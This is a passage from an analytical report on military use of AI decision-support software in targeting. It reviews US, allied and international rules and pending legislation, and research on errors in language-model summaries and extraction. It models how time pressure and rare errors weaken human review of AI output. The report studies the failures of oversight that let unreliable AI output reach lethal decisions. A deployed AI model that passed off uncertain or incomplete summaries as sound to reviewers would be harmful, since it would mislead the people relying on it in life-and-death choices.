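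The directive excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover software that recommends targets. Maven Smart System, for example, produces lists, maps and options, and other equipment fires the weapon. The boundary is not clear-cut, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as "cuing potential targets to operators". The directive applies to that function when it is part of a missile launcher, but apparently not when it runs on a server and sends its results to an analyst's screen. The department's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly enough to include related equipment, so a lawyer could argue that Maven belongs to one, but the Pentagon has given no public sign that it reads the directive this way.

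If Maven were brought under the directive, the three officials would still not have to approve it, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. The software would have to pass realistic tests against an adversary trying to deceive it. Its technology and data sources would have to be open to audit, and the services would have to certify that its operators were trained to exercise judgment. These requirements would help an analyst reviewing a summary, but the directive would still not require anyone to approve the summary.

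The White House memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review the directive every year. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) had listed the January 2023 version as the most recent. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in June to ask how the department would keep a rewrite on such a "compressed" timetable from harming American and allied troops.

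No public report of the update seems to have appeared by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the new text without announcing it. Until a new version becomes public, nobody outside the government can confirm whether the requirement for human judgment has changed or the exclusion for targeting software remains.

### The 2026 revision of targeting doctrine

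In April this year, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg News obtained the text and described it on 25 June in a report that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon had last updated the doctrine in September 2024, and the latest public edition is from 2018.

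A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. It anticipates a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which this report calls "on the loop". The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

These passages are a forecast and do not authorise any particular system. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements could be true today. But doctrine influences how staffs train and what they ask suppliers to build, and American commanders follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. The official's assurance also depends on which decisions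 count as critical. Approving a strike surely counts, but few officers would say the same of approving a two-sentence summary.

The doctrine also warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on automation stresses that it does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war, whatever tool they use. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide them.

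One potential benefit it describes is that AI could quickly compare data from several platforms to corroborate what each has collected. This could help a great deal where the sources are independent. A drone image of soldiers at the mill, for example, would support the villager's account. A model that counts matching statements could also rate three text reports as strong confirmation when they only repeat that account and add no support.

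### The law of war and allied rules

The most widely binding rule on this subject is Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. It obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances at the time. Britain and Australia are parties to the protocol. The United States and Israel are not, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions in attack.

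This duty applies to the people who plan the attack, whatever tools they use, so it covers decision support. It doesn't prescribe a review step or specify how much checking is feasible when planners are busy. What is feasible depends partly on software design. If the planner can open report 217 with one click from the target file, it is hard to argue that reading it was not feasible. That argument is much easier to make if the report sits in another unit's archive and the target may leave within minutes.

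Britain has the broadest departmental directive among the allies considered here. Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, covers AI across defence, including systems that only inform decisions. It is binding within the ministry but not a statute. Projects must assess ethical risks and make human responsibility clear. For weapons, British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in identifying, selecting and attacking targets, which is about as flexible as the American wording.

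In a 2019 paper to the UN, Australia described its approach as a "system of control" that applies throughout a weapon's life. The system includes legal reviews, testing, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures, so human control does not depend on a single approval just before the weapon fires. This is a sensible way to think about report 217, where the decisive error happened long before anyone proposed a strike. However, the paper was about autonomous weapons, and it describes controls without creating new legal duties.

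Israel's stated policy comes closest to requiring human review of the output itself. In 2024 the Israel Defense Forces described their targeting systems as tools for analysts and stated that their directives require analysts to examine each identified target independently. These directives bind the soldiers under them, but the army has not published the text, so outsiders cannot tell how long an examination should take or which sources an analyst must consult.

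The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, says that endorsing states should train the people who use or approve military AI well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. The State Department says military AI includes decision-support systems as well as weapons. More than fifty states have endorsed the declaration, including Britain and Australia, but it is not legally binding. It also relies on training to deal with automation bias, and whether training is enough is an empirical question.

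The UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, held under a convention on conventional weapons, have yet to produce a treaty. A group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2016, and Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over what such a weapon is. Even a strict ban might not affect Maven, because a system that gives a ranked list to a human who then decides is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definitions.

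| Source | Binding? | Does it reach decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the department | Generally no, unless the function is part of a weapon system |
| US joint targeting doctrine | Authoritative, with room for a commander's judgment | Yes |
| Duty of precaution | Yes, as law | Yes, through the people who plan and decide |
| British JSP 936 | Yes, within the ministry | Yes |
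| Australian "system of control" paper | No, though it describes binding rules | Partly, through targeting procedures |
| Israeli army directives | Yes, within the army | Yes, by the army's account |
| 2023 Political Declaration | No | Yes |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No treaty so far | Mostly no |

### Contract terms

A supplier can impose its own review duty through the conditions of use that its customers accept. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about such conditions. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) traces the dispute to a 9 January order in which Hegseth called for a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. It argued that the technology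 was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

If the Pentagon had agreed, the contract would have required a human check just before the strike in any operation that used Claude. The earlier steps would not have changed. A planner could still have used the model to summarise report 217, fill in the table and put the mill at the top of a list without breaking a condition about the final decision.

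Such conditions are also hard to enforce. A supplier rarely sees what users do on a classified network, and its strongest sanction is to withdraw the model. NSPM-11 is meant to remove that sanction. According to Small Wars Journal's summary (2026), the memorandum requires government contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to its policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. A US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline that ran beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

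The Pentagon can reasonably defend its position on the grounds that an elected government, rather than a software company, should decide how its forces fight. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work in the middle of an operation. But under "any lawful use", a supplier's conditions no longer add anything to the law, so any duty to review an output has to come from the government's own rules. For targeting software, those rules are the doctrine and the duty of precaution.

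### Bills before Congress

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would class AI as "high-consequence" if it supports lethal targeting decisions, including through "intelligence fusion or target recommendation". An official at or above the level of under secretary, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, would have to approve such an application in writing before forces could use it in operations. The department would first have to test it, document its known failures, set up logs and train its users. The department would normally also have to notify Congress 15 days before the first deployment.

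Under the bill, AI could support a decision on the use of force but "may not substitute for accountable human judgment". Each application would need an identified decision-maker, or a chain of them, trained in its failure modes. They would need access to the information behind significant outputs, as far as technically feasible, and the "practical ability" to override the system.

These provisions cover every part of a working gate except the reviewer's time, for which the bill sets no minimum. A court or inspector might, however, read "practical ability" as including enough time to use it. The written approval would apply to the application as a whole, as with autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, so no one would have to approve each output. It is also unclear whether the brigade desk's summarising tool would count as "intelligence fusion". If the department classed it as ordinary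 office software, the bill would not cover the step at which the families were dropped from the record.

The published text of another Senate bill, S. 4682, has a wider scope. Its section on human judgment applies to any "autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, acquires or operates.

The annual defence bill is more likely to pass than either of them. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" from policy into law. According to Liang, it would also require systems to allow supervision and intervention, and to record the data and logic behind target selection. Such records could let an investigator trace the strike on the mill back to report 217. The committee's version would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could show how often errors are caught only at a late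 stage.

The House version is shorter. It would instruct the Pentagon to update its directive and, according to Liang, leave more of the details to the department. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the House committee, concerned about AI-generated target lists, wants to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection. Based on these two accounts, the House text addresses decision support more directly, while the Senate text sets firmer requirements for systems.

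The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July. The Senate version has been stalled since a procedural vote failed that month, and staff from the two committees have been negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that the final text could appear within days. That text may keep, weaken or drop the sections on human judgment. Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not finish work on them. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate's AI sections are largely based, would then probably become chairman of the Senate committee.

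According to the Institute for Law & AI, Congress included in the 2026 defence act a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the department uses. The framework should help the department choose better models, but it does not add human review of their outputs.

### Whether decision support needs its own rule

Those who think the existing arrangements are enough base their case on command responsibility. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". They argue that intelligence contained errors long before language models, that the vetting, validation and legal review of targets exist largely to find those errors, and that a target from a model goes through the same steps as one from an informant.

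Two retired generals discuss AI in targeting in Task & Purpose. Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, favours using AI in target selection because it can search far more data than people can. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, says that what matters most is whether AI supports the kill chain or controls it. On this view, the priority is to keep humans in charge of the strike. A special rule for every supporting tool could slow a staff down without adding to anyone's responsibility.

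Others argue that the distinction between support and control has become hard to apply. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the software kill chain as a weapon system, with regulation, doctrine and training to match. Just Security more cautiously recommends that the Pentagon update its definitions without overhauling them. It too notes that AI agents that propose courses of action don't fit clearly into the current categories, and that future autonomy may lie mainly in the network that connects the weapons.

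The law of war provides another argument for a new rule, because it judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If the target file contained no trace of the families and gave no reason for doubt, the commander who approved the strike may have broken no law. The analyst who accepted the summary did not decide to attack. Everyone in the chain has some responsibility, but possibly nobody is at fault for missing the families. Command responsibility still gives officers a strong motive to build a careful staff, though it does much less to help them find one wrong summary among 400.

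The advocates of a new rule have the better argument on this narrower point, but calling the software a weapon would not be enough, because Directive 3000.09 would still not require anyone to approve individual outputs. Better testing is needed and would help. KJZZ reported that six of the ten project officials whom the Government Accountability Office surveyed had identified risks in using their systems in operations.

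A more useful rule might require the vetter to open the original report behind every fact on which a target depends, and to record having done so. If five of the day's 400 reports supported a nominated target, checking them at five minutes each would take 25 minutes, compared with 33 hours for all 400. Under this rule, the vetter would find the families in report 217. The rule would not help if the cellar were mentioned only in a different report that the software had linked to the mill in Upper Dravno.

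## How errors in summaries and extracted names look to a reviewer

How an error appears on the screen partly determines whether a reviewer opens the original report or checks other reports. Reviewers can spot some errors as soon as they open the passage behind a statement, but they can find others only by reading the whole report or comparing every report on the subject.

| Error | What the reviewer sees | Least work that reveals it |
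|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A specific, plausible statement | Opening the cited passage, which lacks the fact |
| Lost hedge | A clear, confident statement | Opening the cited passage, if the hedge is in it |
| Wrong date or place | A field in the correct format | Opening the cited passage and the report's header |
| Two people merged | One unusually full record | Comparing all the reports filed under that record |
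| One person split | Two short records, or just one of them | Reading the output, if both records appear together; otherwise searching the whole database |
| Dropped fact | Nothing | Reading the whole report |
| One source counted several times | Reports that agree | Reading all the reports and finding out where each claim came from |

The output alone is seldom enough, because models write equally fluent sentences about things that are in the source and things that are not.

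### Invented facts, lost hedges and wrong dates

Invented facts, the best-known fault of language models, are among the easier errors to check and may be fairly rare in extracted records. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) describes a research system that turns the evidence it finds into linked records. A check of 6,014 extracted links found that 2.4 per cent were faulty in some way and 0.65 per cent had no basis in the evidence. The check could not count anything the model had failed to extract.

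A model is more likely to invent information when its input is bad. Anderson, Benítez and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets*, had GPT-4o mini answer questions about scanned Colombian newspaper articles on violence. In 4 of the 514 articles that they checked by hand, the scanning software had produced unreadable text, and the model answered the questions anyway. The nearest equivalent at the brigade desk would be a garbled radio transcript, and the reviewer would only have to open it to see that nothing legible supports the answer.

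Lost hedges seem to be much more common. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models change the certainty of a text when they reword it. Some of their material came from radiology reports, which resemble field reports in that a trained observer describes a specific thing and is often unsure what it is. Five models changed the certainty of 24 to 38 per cent of the radiology sentences they paraphrased. Across the medical tasks, four of the five raised certainty more often than they lowered it. In one case, the original said a lung disease "possibly" explained a finding, and the model stated that it did.

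Half of the 800 sentences were chosen because they contained a hedge or similar wording, so the rate for ordinary text is probably lower. For complete radiology reports, the rate was 2 to 5 per cent of sentences, although the researchers had not fully validated that measurement. At that rate, two-sentence summaries of the brigade's 400 daily reports would contain 16 to 40 altered sentences.

Better instructions help only a little. In tests on scientific text, when models were told to preserve certainty, they raised it about as often as they lowered it, but about 40 per cent of the rewrites still changed it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that asking for a faithful summary led to more overgeneralisation, except in Claude models. In the tests by Belem and colleagues, however, Claude models also changed the certainty of many sentences.

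A reviewer who checks the cited passage will usually notice if the summary has dropped a "possibly". Smaller shifts in certainty are harder to judge, even with both texts side by side. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two texts was more certain, agreement among the participants was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A wrong date or place looks like any other entry. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (2026), on turning disaster reports into database entries, lists likely cases of a model entering the year of publication as the year of the event. It also lists epicentres and rivers that the model may have entered as the places a disaster hit. Both mistakes are easy to make with field reports. In report 217, the villager said that Marek's company might have moved "last week", and a model could date the move to the day of the report. It could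 also enter the patrol's own position as the enemy's, and an analyst who trusted that row would place the enemy where friendly troops are standing.

### How accurate extraction is on conflict reports

Among public examples with error rates, the Colombian articles are the closest match for the brigade's table-filling task. Anderson and colleagues found that the model entered the wrong location for 7 of the 514 articles (1.4 per cent), a wrong or missing armed group for 18 (3.5 per cent), and the wrong number of victims for 53 (10.3 per cent). One article reported 14 dead and 23 injured, and the model entered 14 victims. Between 10 and 15 per cent of the rows had at least one of the three fields wrong, depending on how often these errors fell in the same article.

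The articles cover the right subject, but journalists wrote and edited them. The researchers also removed 59,380 articles that covered several events, because the model had trouble distinguishing the events. Patrol reports often cover several events, which would raise the error rate. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

People can be more accurate than this under good conditions. *LEMONADE* (2025) uses data from ACLED, a project in which about 200 specialists record political violence worldwide. Fewer than 1 per cent of the individual entries they coded contained an error. Missing entities were still more common than wrong event types, affecting 32 events compared with 5. ACLED's researchers know the region and the language and can discuss hard cases with one another, which an analyst with 108 seconds per report cannot do.

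Few tests on military text have been published. *CMNIE* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese military news, examines the output of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. The model missed events, confused participants' roles and cut the names of units, equipment and places at the wrong point. At the brigade desk, this last error might shorten "2nd Company, 14th Brigade" to "14th Brigade", and the table would show a brigade where there was only a company. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot summarised a mission report well, but this was an informal trial.

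Armed forces can already buy software for this step. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Palantir's MetaConstellation, which searches text feeds for hostile actors, their locations and their intent. Palantir does not seem to have published error rates for it, so civilian tests have to serve as a guide.

### People merged and people split

A reviewer can miss an error in linking names to records even after opening the cited passage. Suppose a database contains two Captain Mareks, one who commands an infantry company and one who runs a supply depot sixty kilometres away. The software files a new report about the supply officer under the infantry officer. The passage mentions a Captain Marek, so it appears to support the entry. To find the error, the reviewer would have to compare all the reports under that record and notice, for example, that the captain appears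 to have been in two places on the same afternoon.

One false match can do a lot of damage, because linking software may infer that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. If one Marek's record draws on six reports and the other's on nine, a single wrong link creates one officer with fifteen. *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (2026) describes a language model matching two different entities in film records. Evidence from neighbouring records outweighed that match before whole groups merged. This safeguard corrected about 12 per cent of the model's early false matches in the film data.

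Splits are common in material full of aliases. *CORE-KG* (Meher, Domeniconi and Correa-Cabrera, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to extract people, places, vehicles and routes from 20 US court opinions on human smuggling. With a standard method, 30.4 per cent of the entries duplicated another, and the central figure in one case appeared as two people, once under a full name and once under the surname alone. An improved method, which first matched different names for the same thing, reduced the duplication to 20.3 per cent. Court opinions are tidier than field reports, but both refer to the same man as "the driver" in one sentence and by name in the next.

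A reviewer can spot a split from the output alone if the two rows are next to each other. An analyst whose search returns only one of them sees a short record and has no reason to suspect another. Splits also inflate counts, so an enemy company listed under three spellings could look like three companies. *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses* (2025) found that seven language models, working from scanned text, tended to produce more entities than the documents contained, partly because of spelling mistakes.

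### Dropped facts

Omissions are the hardest errors to find because missing information "leaves no output span to inspect" (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*). A reviewer who checks every sentence in the summary of report 217 against its cited passage will probably restore the "may have", but won't find the families in the cellar, because none of those passages mentions them. To find them, the reviewer has to read the whole report, so the summary saves no time.

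Omissions also appear to be the more common error in summaries of long files. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI summaries of patient charts, in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements. But in another evaluation it cites, 47 per cent of GPT-4's summaries of emergency department visits had omissions and 42 per cent had invented statements.

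Their own test found many more omissions per summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised 25 hospital stays, and a program picked out the ten most likely omissions from each summary for two doctors to judge. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten. The 147 chart summaries averaged about one omission for every three summaries. The figures are not directly comparable because the models, records and standards differed, but part of the gap is probably because the program showed the doctors exactly which sentences might be missing.

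Hospital files are structured like intelligence files. Several people write them over several days and repeat one another, and an important detail may appear only once. The hospital stays that Lin and colleagues studied averaged about 580 sentences of notes each.

Most of those sentences don't belong in a summary. By an automated count, 63.5 per cent of them had no counterpart in the summaries that clinicians wrote. Whether leaving something out is an error depends on who will read the summary. An officer planning a strike on the mill needs to know about the families in the cellar, but one looking for spare trucks doesn't. If both use the same two-sentence summary, a reviewer who approves it for the officer looking for trucks may be approving an error for the one planning the strike.

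Automatic checks of the text have had limited success so far. Karkehabadi and colleagues built 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which only one summary contained a particular fact. The best existing method they tried scored 0.64 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their own method scored 0.83, but this fell to about 0.6 once they adjusted for its sensitivity to wording.

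A document can also look complete because it has something under every heading. Kumar's *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared 121 professional situation reports on five disasters with 261 written by DeepSeek models from social media posts. For Cyclone Idai, one AI grader scored the best machine-written set 0.827 out of 1 for coverage of the expected topics, and the professional reports 0.821. But across the three main disasters, the machine-written reports contained 5 to 11 per cent of the figures in official reports from the same day.

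Of these tests, Kumar's involves the type of document closest to a military situation report, but the input was public posts rather than accounts from trained observers. Most of the missing figures were not in the posts, so a better model could not have recovered them. A reviewer with only the finished report could not tell whether a figure was missing from the posts or left out by the model. In a similar test on peacebuilding, *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025), two experts gave machine-written reports 62 to 64 per cent of the available points for relevance and completeness.

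### Several reports from one source

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a standard formula for how much agreement between reports is worth. If k reports are equally precise and their errors are normally distributed with correlation ρ, they count as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent reports. Three reports with unrelated errors (ρ = 0) count as three. If ρ is 0.5, they count as 1.5, and if all three repeat one person's mistake (ρ = 1), they count as one.

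Some models are more likely to accept a false claim when they see several copies of the same report. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four models false claims about invented people, supported either by one news report or by identical reports from three outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted 6 per cent of the claims after one report and 71 per cent after three copies. For phi4, the share rose from 21 to 90 per cent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose from 64 to 76 per cent, which could be chance, but the model accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. Adding a note that the identical copies came from one story reduced Gemini's rate to zero but made little difference to Llama 3.2 and phi4.

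These claims were much simpler than intelligence reports, and the models were small or are now dated. Newer models can follow an instruction to count each source once, even when doing so is wrong. When Shao and colleagues gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both followed it in all 744 cases in which reports from the same source had independent errors. Their probability estimates became less accurate, because the extra reports contained real information. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models could recognise several papers as reports of the same medical trial and still give them too much weight as evidence.

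Models can also find agreement where there is none. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) classifies 300 errors that Gemma-4-31B made when comparing pairs of narratives. In 21.7 per cent of them, the model had matched passages on related subjects that did not overlap or conflict as the task required. A reviewer can catch this error by reading the two passages. When the cited passages are copies of one another, however, reading them makes the problem worse, because each one supports the claim and makes the reviewer more confident.

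### One sighting from field report to assessment

On the same hypothetical day as report 217, a sentry at an observation post sends report 305 about something near a barn. The report passes through the brigade's system in three steps.

| Stage | Text | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Field report | "18:40. Possibly a mortar tube going into barn east of Lower Dravno. 1,200 metres, poor light, a few seconds. Second sentry thinks drainpipe." | |
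| Summary | "Enemy mortar moved into barn east of Lower Dravno at 18:40." | "Possibly", the poor view and the second sentry's doubt |
| Database record | Mortar; quantity 1; Lower Dravno; 18:40; report 305 | The barn |
| Assessment | "Two units report at least one enemy mortar in Lower Dravno." | The fact that both reports go back to one sentry |

A reviewer who compares the summary with the field report can easily see the problem. The next reviewer compares the database row with the summary, and the two match. The table has no column for uncertainty, so even a model working directly from the sentry's words would have had nowhere to record what the sentry said about the drainpipe.

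The second unit in the assessment is a neighbouring battalion that heard the sentry on the radio. It mentions the mortar in its own report the next morning, and the model turns this into another row with a new date and report number. The analyst who writes the assessment now has two rows from two units on two days. An editor who checks the assessment against the database will find that they match. Nobody after the first step has seen the word "possibly", and nothing in the later documents would lead them to look for it.

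Repeated rewriting tends to make statements sound more certain. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output up to five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the radiology sentences after one round and 40 per cent after five. The share with lowered certainty hardly changed, presumably because nothing in a confident sentence prompts a model to add doubt. In scientific text, most of the change came in the first round.

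### AI-written text that comes back as a source

The assessment then goes into the same system that holds the reports. A week later, a planner asks the system's assistant about enemy weapons near Lower Dravno. The search finds the assessment, two summaries and two database rows, and the assistant's answer cites all five. They all derive from a few seconds of observation in poor light. If the planner pastes the answer into a briefing and files the briefing in the system, the next search will find six items.

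Software that looks for copied text is unlikely to flag an article that a language model has reworded. The detector that Metales and colleagues tested linked 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints to the original article. Three language models then each reworded 200 articles, and the detector linked none of the rewrites to their originals. A method that compared names in the text recognised most of the machine rewrites, but only 17 per cent of real articles that shared a source.

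Machine-written reports may also lack details that would help a reader trace a claim. In all 12 of Kumar's comparisons across the five disasters, they gave information such as their own date, issuing organisation and report number less often than the professional reports did. If the battalion's morning report gave no time or originating unit for the mortar sighting, even a suspicious analyst would struggle to connect the sighting with report 305.

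The field report itself may be partly machine-written, since the Pentagon already has an agent for spot reports. If the sentry gives such an agent a few rough phrases, the agent can drop the word "possibly" before report 305 reaches the brigade. A vetter who opens the original will then find a sentence that reports a mortar as certain, and the summary will match it. The sentry's wording may survive in the prompt records that the Army must keep, but the vetter would need a reason to check them.

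## How time pressure, volume and rare errors weaken review

A reviewer can catch a lost "possibly" by opening the field report, but only if there is time to open it. With N outputs, of which a share e is wrong, and a detection rate of d, the number of errors that get past a review gate is:

errors that pass = N × e × (1 − d)

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses the same expression for a single output. The detection rate must count only the errors a reviewer stops, because people do not always act on what they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and disagreed with 44 per cent of the errors the researchers had planted. Yet they changed their own ratings about as often after a correct AI rating (17 per cent) as after a wrong one (21 per cent).

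### A day at the intelligence desk

The figures in this example are invented. Of the brigade desk's 400 daily summaries, 3 per cent are wrong, so 12 errors reach the reviewers. The two reviewers have 16 hours between them to check summaries against the field reports. At six minutes per summary, they can check 160, and they catch 60 per cent of the errors in those. They skim the other 240 for a few seconds each, without opening the reports, and catch 20 per cent of the errors.

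If the errors are spread evenly across the summaries, the checked summaries contain 4.8 of them and the skimmed ones 7.2. The reviewers miss 1.9 errors in the summaries they check and 5.8 in those they skim, so about 7.7 errors get through. The review removes roughly a third of the errors, although both reviewers work a full day and all the summaries that pass carry an approval.

Suppose the number of summaries increases but the hours available for review do not. The reviewers can still check only 160, so they skim every additional summary.

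| Summaries a day | Errors that reach the gate | Overall detection rate | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 52% | 2.9 |
| 400 | 12 | 36% | 7.7 |
| 800 | 24 | 28% | 17.3 |
| 1,600 | 48 | 24% | 36.5 |

Each time the volume doubles, the number of errors that pass more than doubles.

The reviewers could instead spend less time on each summary. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies a rule from search theory in which the chance that a reviewer has missed an error so far shrinks by the same proportion every minute. By that rule, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors in six minutes would catch 37 per cent in three, and 24 per cent in the 108 seconds that a lone analyst has for each report. The rule probably overstates the share caught at short times, because the reviewer spends some of those seconds opening the right report.

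The error rate is hard to know. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a comparison in which clinicians found errors in 6.2 per cent of AI-written medical notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 per cent of the same notes. At a desk with 400 summaries a day, those rates would mean about 25 or 98 wrong summaries.

Pressure reduces the time available for each check, but it is less clear whether it also makes reviewers more credulous. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review that focuses on healthcare, lists workload, task complexity and time constraints among the influences on over-reliance. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which neither complex tasks nor interruptions led to more over-reliance errors. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found the bias even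 among people with only one task, typically a diagnosis in which the machine's output was hard to verify. A quiet shift would therefore not remove the problem if checking a summary still meant searching another unit's archive.

### What a second reviewer adds

An error passes two reviewers only when both miss it. If they work independently and catch shares d₁ and d₂ of errors, this happens with probability (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂). Two such reviewers who each catch 60 per cent would together catch 84 per cent.

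A second review, however, leaves less time for other summaries. If both of the desk's reviewers checked the same summaries, they could cover only 80 in their 16 hours. They would miss very little in those 80, but they would have to skim the other 320, and about 8.1 errors would pass, slightly more than before. A second review is worthwhile for the few summaries on which a target depends, but it is a poor use of time for all 400.

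The multiplication also assumes that an error one reviewer missed is no harder than average for the other. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested this with AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and all of them together caught 93, so different reviewers found different errors. But the seven errors that every system missed were all deleted passages. Two human reviewers would probably miss dropped facts too if neither reads the whole report.

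People who work side by side may add even less. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a failed attempt to raise the detection rate for rare objects by having two people search together.

A second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's approval can reasonably check less. If the first reviewer has caught 60 per cent of the errors, only about 1.2 per cent of the approved summaries are still wrong, compared with 3 per cent before. In Lijo's model, reviewers stop when another minute of checking is no longer likely to be worth it. If the first reviewer has already reached that point, a second one who trusts the first has almost no reason to start. Suppose the second reviewer's detection rate drops from 60 to 20 per cent on seeing the approval. The file would still show two signatures, but the pair would catch 68 per cent of errors instead of 84.

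### Rare errors and long watches

People miss a target more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs that together looked somewhat like an X-ray of a suitcase. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports.

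*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In most of them, 2 to 5 per cent of the pictures contained a target, a range that includes the 3 per cent in the invented desk example. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, a large shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell a target from its surroundings did not measurably decline. The analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

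A leading explanation for why reviewers miss rare errors is that people stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing. An analyst who has just approved thirty correct summaries might close the next report before reaching its last line, which mentions families in a cellar.

The effect may be weaker in actual review work than in the laboratory. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that the average reported shift is too high. The shift was also larger when people got feedback on their answer after every picture. In some tasks that are more like document review, such as comparing two faces, the shift appeared only with this feedback. Reviewers seldom find out what they missed, so they get less reinforcement for the habit of answering "nothing wrong".

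Some dangerous errors are much rarer than errors in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A summary that leaves out civilians at a proposed target might be that rare.

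Attention also fades with time on duty, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. During the two-hour watch, they missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour. An analyst who reads and types has more to do than Mackworth's watchers, so the analyst's attention may fade more slowly. But the analyst's shift lasts twelve hours, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the end of a shift among the times when clinicians are least likely to catch a machine's errors.

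In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays. They concluded that people miss the rare targets mainly when their minds wander. If this also holds for text, a reviewer who wants to do well may still lose focus during a long run of correct summaries.

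### When a better model weakens the gate

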